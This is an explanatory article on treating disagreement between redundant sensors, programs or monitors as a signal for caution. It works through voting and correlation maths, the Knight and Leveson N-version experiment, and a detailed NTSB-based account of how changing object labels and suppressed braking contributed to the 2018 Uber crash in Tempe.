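# Disagreement between independent channels as a trigger for caution in AI systems

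## What it means when independent channels disagree

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the same judgement by more than one route, and each route is a channel. A self-driving car may look for obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A hospital may have both a radiologist and a program read a breast scan. A company that lets an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks by itself) work on its servers may have several other programs monitor it. A channel can be a sensor with its software, a human reader or a monitor, which is a model, rule program or person that checks an AI system's actions and can flag or block them.

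Designers add a second channel partly because it may be right when the first is wrong. Disagreement between the two also gives a warning that one channel alone cannot. If the camera software reports a clear road and the radar software reports an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong, and a simple comparison shows this before anybody knows the right answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who advocated using two computers, which at the time meant people who did calculations.

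What the system should do after the warning is a harder matter.

### The responses open to a system

The simplest response to a disagreement is to carry on. The designer decides in advance which channel takes priority, and the system acts on that channel's output regardless of the other's.

Fusion means combining the data or outputs of several channels into one estimate. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveys the usual methods for self-driving cars. They range from weighted sums, which give more weight to channels with smaller errors, to Bayesian methods, which also track the uncertainty of the estimate. Fusion suits channels that differ because of ordinary measurement noise, but it can do badly when one of them has failed. For example, if one channel puts an obstacle at 40 metres and another puts it at 80, a plain average puts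 it at 60, where neither channel detected anything.

Voting keeps the outputs separate and counts them. Under a k-out-of-n rule, the system acts when at least k of its n channels call for the action. With two channels, a system using a one-out-of-two rule brakes if either channel reports an obstacle, and one using a two-out-of-two rule brakes only if both do. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm (a report of a nonexistent hazard) on 1% of clear stretches, independently of the other. The one-out-of-two system then misses 0.01% of obstacles and brakes unnecessarily on 1.99% of clear stretches. The two-out-of-two system misses 1.99% of obstacles and brakes unnecessarily on 0.01% of clear stretches. Designers of shutdown systems for industrial plants accept the false alarms. Littlewood and colleagues describe protection systems in which two programs run on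 separate hardware and either can order a shutdown regardless of the other.

The remaining responses pass the decision on or give up the planned action. In deferral, the system hands the decision to another decision-maker already present, such as a driver or a second model. In escalation, it refers the case to a reviewer with more authority or information while the action is on hold. A halt stops the action, or the whole system, without waiting for another judgement. A fallback is a simpler, prepared behaviour, such as pulling over, that takes over when the main one can no longer be relied on. Engineers use the word "arbitration" for whatever rule or person chooses among all these responses when the channels disagree.

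*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems, already in service by the 1980s, that responded to disagreement between two programs by halting. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a fixed delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to fly on and land. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

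Both designs rely on a nearby safe state, which a car often lacks. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that stopping can be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They also ask what a car should do when two active channels disagree. Their own design gives the channels unequal roles. A main channel drives, and a simpler, more predictable supervisor channel checks it for critical errors. If the supervisor finds one, it takes over and steers the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, for instance by moving to the side of the road.

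### Detecting an error and locating it

A disagreement between two channels shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong.

Suppose two channels answer a question that has only two possible answers. Each is wrong with probability p = 0.01, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. Both are wrong in p² of cases, or 0.01%. Exactly one is wrong in 2p(1−p) of cases, or 1.98%, and these are the cases in which the channels disagree. In a million cases there are 19,800 disagreements, and each channel is wrong in half of them. The channels agree in the other 980,200 cases, and their answer is wrong in 100 of those, or about 0.01%.

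So when the channels agree, they are wrong about a hundredth as often as either channel alone, but when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Choosing between them at random gets 9,900 of the disputed cases wrong. Adding the 100 shared errors makes 10,000, the same 1% error rate as a single channel. If the channels differ in quality, always siding with the better one doesn't help either. When one errs 1% of the time and the other 5%, the weaker one is at fault in about 84% of disagreements, but a system that always sides with the better channel just has that channel's error rate. For a yes-or-no question of this kind, the second channel is useful only if disagreement triggers something new, such as another opinion, a fallback or a halt.

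The classic way to locate the error is to add a third channel, so that two can outvote one. If three independent channels each have a probability p = 1% of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³, about 0.03%, and the system never has to stop and ask. Some carmakers apply this two-out-of-three rule to cameras, radar and lidar. Littlewood and colleagues describe another arrangement, which uses four programs in two pairs. If the programs in one pair disagree, that pair switches off and leaves the work to the other, so the system isolates the fault without identifying which program was wrong.

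Real channels often output numbers rather than yes or no, so they can disagree even when nothing has failed. For example, two correct programs may round differently. The designer has to choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement, and a tight threshold flags trivial differences. Versions of safety software have disagreed in service, but Littlewood and colleagues caution that some of these disagreements may have come from temporary hardware faults or from two correct programs that happened to differ.

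### When errors come together

The figures above depend heavily on the channels being independent. Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a lidar at the same moment, and two models that learned from the same data can miss the same things. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several channels fail together. Redundant hardware can fail this way too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

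A correlation coefficient ρ measures how far the errors of two channels go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the channels always fail on the same cases. If both channels have error rate p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1−p).

The table applies this to a million yes-or-no cases in which each channel errs 10,000 times.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels disagree | 19,800 | 17,820 | 9,900 |
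| Both wrong, so they agree | 100 | 1,090 | 5,050 |
| Error rate when they agree | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| Share of each channel's errors hidden in agreement | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, about half of each channel's errors occur when the channels agree, so they stay hidden. Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the hidden errors by eleven. Disagreements also become less frequent as the correlation rises, falling by half between the first column and the last, although neither channel has improved. An operator who tracks only the disagreement rate might mistake this for progress. Only checking the channels' outputs against the true answers can show whether the channels have become more accurate or just more alike.

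### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Students at the two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

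The programs were individually very reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used the observed failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ to compute the probability that no program fails on a given input, P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇), and the probability P₁ that exactly one does. If failures are independent, two or more programs fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. The experiment produced 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. That total was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

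Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but causes errors at the program's limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults appeared at both universities, so attending the same university does not explain them.

A model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 offers an explanation, which Littlewood and colleagues set out. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, with joint probability θ(x)². But some inputs are harder than others, and averaging over all of them gives

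P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance replaces ρp(1−p) in the earlier formula. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. In a toy example with five inputs, Littlewood and colleagues get a failure rate of 0.0058 for one program. If failures were independent, both programs would fail together at a rate of 0.000034. The true joint rate is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.64. In this model, keeping the teams apart cannot remove the effect, because it comes from the problem rather than from contact between them. Designers can try to require different methods, such as different programming languages or physical principles, in the hope that what is hard for one channel is easy for the other.

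The experiment drew years of criticism, most of it from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, who held that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objected that the rival study counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. The difference matters because voters compare outputs, and faults that looked unrelated in the code had still made programs fail on the same input. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group had tested programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

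A better reply to the pessimistic reading, based on the same data, is that correlated channels can still be worth having. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate that two-out-of-three voting on the 27 programs fails, on average, about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the gain would have been roughly 650-fold, so correlation removed most of the benefit but still left a large one. However, some trios did worse than some single programs, and in the NASA data the gain ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold depending on the simulated state of the sensors. Les Hatton had argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions would beat one excellent version for the same money. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini thought this might be true of some projects and not others, with no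 way to tell beforehand.

AI has made the method cheap enough to try again. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and admitted 48 of the resulting programs. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in threes cut the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, largely by suppressing a single bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting could not suppress a geometry mistake that many of the agents shared (they drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them), and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

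Channels seem more likely to fail together on hard inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting delivered less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is a problem for anyone who relies on disagreement as a warning, because warnings are most useful in unusual cases.

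### What caution costs

Caution is worth its price when the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than what it costs. Let q be the probability, given everything the channels have reported, that proceeding does harm; let H be the size of that harm and C the cost of caution. Proceeding costs qH on average. The system should therefore be cautious when

qH > C,

or, put differently, when q is larger than C/H.

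The rule goes back to work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a machine that may refuse to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the yes-or-no version. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c = 0.2, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and refuse in between. Here c corresponds to C/H. Once c reaches 0.5, the range for refusing disappears, because guessing the more likely answer then has an expected loss no greater than that of refusing.

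In this rule, a disagreement matters only through its effect on q, the probability that the hazard is real. Suppose a hazard is present in one case in a thousand, and two independent channels each err 1% of the time whether or not it is present. If both report the hazard, q is 91%. If both report that all is clear, q is about one in ten million. If only one reports the hazard, the two reports cancel and q returns to the base rate of one in a thousand. The hazard is still almost certainly absent, but q is nearly ten thousand times higher than if both had reported all clear. With C set at 1, caution after a disagreement is worthwhile if H exceeds 1,000. That would justify braking for a possible pedestrian but not for a possible paper bag.

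Correlation also makes agreement less reassuring. With ρ = 0.5, two reports of "all clear" leave q at about one in 195,000, roughly fifty times higher than if the channels were independent. A rule that calls for caution only when channels disagree will miss the cases where both wrongly report "all clear".

Caution often takes the form of asking somebody, and that somebody can be wrong. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, studies this choice. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the risk of a deferred case is the expert's own probability of error, which may change over time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee: consulting an expert pays when it reduces the expected loss by more than the consultation costs. Write r for the reviewer's error rate and D for the cost of the delay, and suppose that a reviewer's mistake does the same harm H. Asking is then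 worthwhile when

(q − r)H > C + D.

Asking a reviewer who errs as often as the system would have brings no benefit. For two equally reliable channels and a question whose answer is yes half the time, q is one half after a disagreement. The system would then be wrong half the time, so a reviewer who is wrong in 10% of cases helps a great deal. Sending that reviewer only the disputed cases, 1.98% of the total, reduces the overall error rate from 1% to about 0.2%. Letting the same reviewer overrule the channels where they agree would raise the error rate in those cases from 0.01% to 10%.

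The value of r has to be estimated from disputed cases, because Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to reviewers too. Inputs on which one channel failed are harder on average than the rest, so a radiologist or engineer with an excellent overall record may do noticeably worse on them. The delay term D also varies widely. It is close to zero for a scan that can wait until the afternoon, but it can exceed everything else in the inequality for a car at motorway speed.

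### Disagreement at one moment and change over time

The comparisons so far are between different channels at the same moment. The outputs of a single channel can also conflict, when its software gives one answer and then a different one a fraction of a second later. Cheng and colleagues list some monitors that check how one module behaves over time and others that check several modules against each other.

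The two signals should be read differently. When one channel changes its answer, the world may have changed, and both answers may have been right. If the world has stayed the same, one answer was wrong, but both came from the same sensor and software, so their errors are likely to be strongly correlated. A channel with a permanent blind spot gives the same wrong answer every time, so it never triggers the alarm. How much a second try reveals depends on the fault. Paul Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 1986 experiment on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail, and Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99% across faults. On Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step, the second copy let the system survive 82% of software failures, since many of them were caused by a temporary state of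 one machine.

Practical designs often mix the two comparisons. The A310's processors did not run in step, so their outputs could differ briefly even when nothing was wrong. A difference led to disconnection only after a fixed delay. A longer delay would screen out more of these harmless differences, but it would also delay disconnection when one of the programs had really failed.

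## How changing labels hid a pedestrian in the Tempe crash

Shortly before ten on the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was being driven by self-driving software that Uber was testing, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software tracked her until the car hit her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or braked for her.

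The fullest reconstruction of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The disagreement was mostly within one channel, which changed its answer from moment to moment. Like the flap computers on the A310, Uber's software waited a fixed time before acting on an alarm, but a car at 44 mph has much less time to spare.

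### How a label became a prediction

The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software fused their data into a single list of objects and gave each object one label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" for anything it could not identify. The sensors did not vote, as they do in some carmakers' systems. Instead, a priority scheme gave some sensors' tracking precedence over others', and a recent observation precedence over an older one. (The lidar also matched the surroundings to a stored map, to confirm where the car was.)

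Each label came with assumptions about where the object was going, which the NTSB calls its goal. The software generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it could assume the same of a bicycle. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, even though Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The software might still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

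The software predicted an object's path from its assumed goal and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes Herzberg as a "brand new object" after each change. A single position gives neither a speed nor a direction, so the software could predict a newly relabelled object's path only from its assumed goal, and an object labelled "other" had no assumed goal.

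### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline, which lists only the changes. Each label and prediction held until the next one replaced it.

| Seconds before impact | Label and its source | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car |
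| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |

Herzberg was already partly in front of the car 1.5 seconds before impact. The software took her for a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right. That would have worked if she had been standing still, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

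The pedestrian's real movement was far simpler than the predictions. At first detection she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left lane. Based on the lane widths, she was moving at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. A straight line through those two positions, extended to the moment of impact, ends in the car's lane. The sensors had therefore collected enough data to predict the collision nearly four seconds before impact, but the software had discarded part of it.

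### A changing label, not a standing conflict

The label passed from one sensor to another only once, at 5.2 seconds, when the lidar's "other" replaced the radar's "vehicle". Every later label came from the lidar, and the last was "bicycle", so the sensors never agreed that a pedestrian was ahead. This timeline does not support some accounts, which describe the crash as a conflict between sensors. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022), a law article about the trade-off between quick and accurate decisions in self-driving cars, says that different sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead and agreed only after the car had hit her.

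The radar may still have produced a different result in the background, since the NTSB published only some of the sensor data. The cameras probably contributed little for most of the approach, because Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. Whatever the other sensors detected, the system based its predictions on labels from one channel, and those labels contradicted each other.

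The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed, but the software's priority scheme discarded that estimate when the lidar's detection took over. The software then treated her as a new object with no history and could not determine a speed. A fusion method that kept the radar's speed estimate alongside the lidar's position would have represented her as moving from the start.

Lost history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had time to build up a new history while Herzberg moved sideways across the lane. It still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it had assigned. The predicted path conflicted with the observed one even though the label was steady. A check that compared each prediction with the object's next few positions might have caught this conflict.

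The software did neither kind of check, as far as the NTSB's description shows. A new label replaced the old one, and the car drove on as if the new label were as reliable as one that had held for five seconds. The car had slowed from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph by the time it detected the emergency, but only because it was approaching an intersection where it had planned to turn right.

### One second of suppressed braking

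The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g), which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second (a jerk of 5 m/s³). A situation counted as an emergency if avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit.

In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a period Uber called action suppression, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

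After the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

The delay began only when avoiding a collision already required more braking than Uber allowed. If the hazard was real and stayed in the way, avoiding it a second later would require even more. The software could therefore brake firmly after the delay only if the danger had eased, for example because the object had moved or the original estimate had been wrong. For a persistent hazard, the likely outcome was an alert and a gentle slowdown just before the crash. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the recorded data do not show whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

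The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining this delay with withholding hard braking when the car could no longer avoid a crash. Even then, braking hard can save a pedestrian's life by lowering the impact speed.

### Whether the car could have stopped

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 44 mph, v is 19.7 metres per second. With a at 7 m/s², the distance is

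19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres,

which the car covers in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. But this assumes that full braking starts instantly. With a build-up limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that time the car travels about 25 metres and slows to 14.8 metres per second. It then needs another 14.8²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop. The total is about 41 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel at 44 mph.

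The software could have stopped the car within its own limits if it had started braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds suggest that the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact, and it travelled about 19 of them during the second of suppression. Removing the delay alone would not have stopped the car in time. Immediate braking under the 5 m/s³ limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph only to the low or mid thirties, because brake pressure would still have been building up for most of the remaining time. With a build-up limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the same rough calculation gives an impact speed in the low twenties. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate it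 would have needed about 21 metres to stop, nearly all the distance left, and more in practice because brakes take time to reach full force.

### Whether the flicker should have slowed the car

Braking gently and early would have worked much better than braking hard at the end. When the label began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 metres away. Braking at about 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it at roughly the point where it hit Herzberg. Even slowing down less would have given her more time to cross. Cooper and Levy argue that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road. Their mistake about the sensors does not affect this argument, because it applies equally to a single sensor whose output keeps changing.

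Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, use the Tempe crash to motivate a rule that a computer can check. Whenever the system detects a new object, it must assign a class within one second, and the object must then keep that class until it disappears. If that proves too strict, they suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. Uber's software had broken the strict rule by 4.2 seconds before impact, when it changed the object's label from "other" to "vehicle" more than a second after first detecting it. That was two seconds before the last moment when braking within Uber's limits could have stopped the car.

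A rule like this works only if the system recognises that it is still tracking the same object. If the software gives an object a new identity with each new label, the checker finds a series of short-lived objects, none of which changes class. Discarding the tracking history could therefore hide the inconsistency as well as the pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also built their checker to test perception software on recorded data before it goes on the road, and they do not propose using it to trigger the brakes.

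Labels change often, which is a reason not to brake at every change. In an ordinary street sequence that Hekmatnejad and colleagues took from a public dataset, image software labelled someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next, all within a fraction of a second, though nobody was in danger. Unnecessary braking can also cause harm. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they show that a following driver may hit a car that slows unexpectedly. Its report also gives no figure for how often labels changed for harmless objects, so the rate of false alarms can't be estimated from it.

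Recent research suggests that false alarms are still a serious obstacle. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that watches the internal activity of a lidar detection program and tries to tell when the program has missed a road user ahead. They compared a version that used single frames with one that used a short sequence of frames. Their main measure was the probability that the monitor gives a higher warning score to a frame with a miss than to a frame without one. Guessing would score 0.5, the single-frame version scored 0.686, and the sequence version scored 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the sequence version also raised an alarm on about 76% of the frames without one, compared with 82% for the single-frame version.

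About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so out of 1,000 frames this monitor would give roughly 145 correct alarms and 640 false ones. An alarm would raise the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. A less sensitive setting, which catches half of the misses, raises it to about 27%. Caution is justified when qH exceeds C, and such an alarm raises q too little to justify emergency braking on its own, though it could justify easing off the accelerator, where C is small. The evidence in Tempe was stronger because the object was large, close to the car's lane and moving towards it, and its label had changed several times in about a second.

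In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell suggested that a car needs only two classes of object: those it must not hit, and those it can safely hit, such as snow or plastic bags. Every label the software gave Herzberg, except perhaps "other", belonged in the first class. But for most of the approach she was not yet in the car's lane, so the software also had to predict where she would go. Labels can help with that, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently. A record of her positions would have been enough here, but the software lost that record each time it changed her label.

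### A supervisor with no warning

Uber relied mainly on the person behind the wheel for protection in an emergency. When the software suppressed its own braking, it in effect left the response to her. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the operator when the suppression began, but the NTSB's final report states that it did not. The alert came a second later, when the suppression ended. Uber expected the operator to have noticed the hazard herself.

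She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows she lowered her eyes about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console, and had looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes.

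Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg ahead under working streetlights. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. This estimate is cautious because it allows the full 2.1 seconds the car would need to stop at 0.92 g. (This figure is unrelated to the 2.1 seconds mentioned earlier.) The car would cover only about 21 metres while braking that hard, so in principle the driver could have started braking later.

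Deferral works only if the other decision-maker is ready to decide. The NTSB cites a large body of research on automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising a machine to pay less attention, and so miss more failures, the better it performs. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

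An alert at the start of the suppression would have given the operator 1.2 seconds, too little for someone who first had to look up and work out what was wrong. Alerting her when the label started changing would have given her 3.8 seconds, but such alerts might have sounded so often that she learned to ignore them.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were available when a person drove, but the car deactivated them whenever Uber's software took control.

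Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands. Uber dealt with this lack of arbitration between the two channels by removing one of them. The NTSB noted that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

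After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded across 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed that ideal sensors detected Herzberg as soon as she was fully within range at 50 metres, and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, but the car was going slightly faster. The three low-speed impacts also imply that the system cut the car's speed by more than 30 mph, although the NTSB lists 28 mph as the maximum reduction for a pedestrian. The result of 17 out of 20 is best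 read as what the system might do in favourable conditions, not as an 85% chance that Herzberg would have survived.

Physical tests gave similar but less precise results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which suggests that a second braking channel would have reduced the harm, even if it would not always have prevented the collision.

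### Uber's changes and the probable cause

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, its software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. At 44 mph, the higher limit shortens the stopping distance from about 41 metres to 31.

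Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's brake command takes priority in different circumstances when the two conflict. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression period. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it comes from a short, familiar loop at low speed. A car at 25 mph needs only about a third of the braking distance it needs at 44 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to brake. The concern about false alarms that led Uber to add the suppression period came from tests at up to 45 mph.

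Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new software included other improvements, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the tracking history. Better recognition might have been enough, because a system that labels her correctly at 88 metres does not have to recover from changing labels. Uber's changes made relabelling less harmful, but none of those the NTSB lists makes repeated relabelling itself a reason to slow down.

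The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention the software's trouble with labels, which appears in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known limitations of its system.

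This ranking is open to question, because the same report describes people as very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber had left one person as the only effective safeguard once its software had withheld the brakes. Still, the operator broke a clear rule, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement calling the crash predictable and avoidable. He blamed much of it on complacency by both the company and the operator.

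Uber said it regretted the crash. It told Beene and Levin (2019), for *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, that it had safety policies and procedures at the time but no formal safety plan. According to Ryan et al. (2024) in *What's my role?*, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case with Herzberg's family out of court.

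## Voting among camera, radar and lidar in BMW and Mobileye systems

BMW and Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driving technology to carmakers, have described designs that keep the camera, radar and lidar channels separate and compare their outputs before the car acts. In Uber's car, by contrast, one sensor's label replaced another's. Both BMW and Mobileye expect their designs to make fewer errors, and they hope to need far less test driving to show that a car is safe.

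*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) is BMW's account of the framework behind its Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 ("L3") on the industry's scale of automation, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Werling and colleagues warn that they gave up some realism, especially in the numbers, to keep their examples clear, so their figures show how the method works and do not measure the car's safety.

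### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

In the main example, the car is following another vehicle through a traffic jam. The vehicle in front steers around one that has stopped partly in the lane, and the obstacle suddenly comes into view. Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once in 50 hours of driving, that the car will hit the obstacle if it does not react, and that one such collision in ten is fatal. To keep fatal crashes of this kind below one in a billion hours, the system may fail in at most

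10⁻⁹ / (1/50 × 1/10) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of the encounters, or one in two million. Showing this directly would take about two million staged encounters without a failure, which no test track could manage in a reasonable time.

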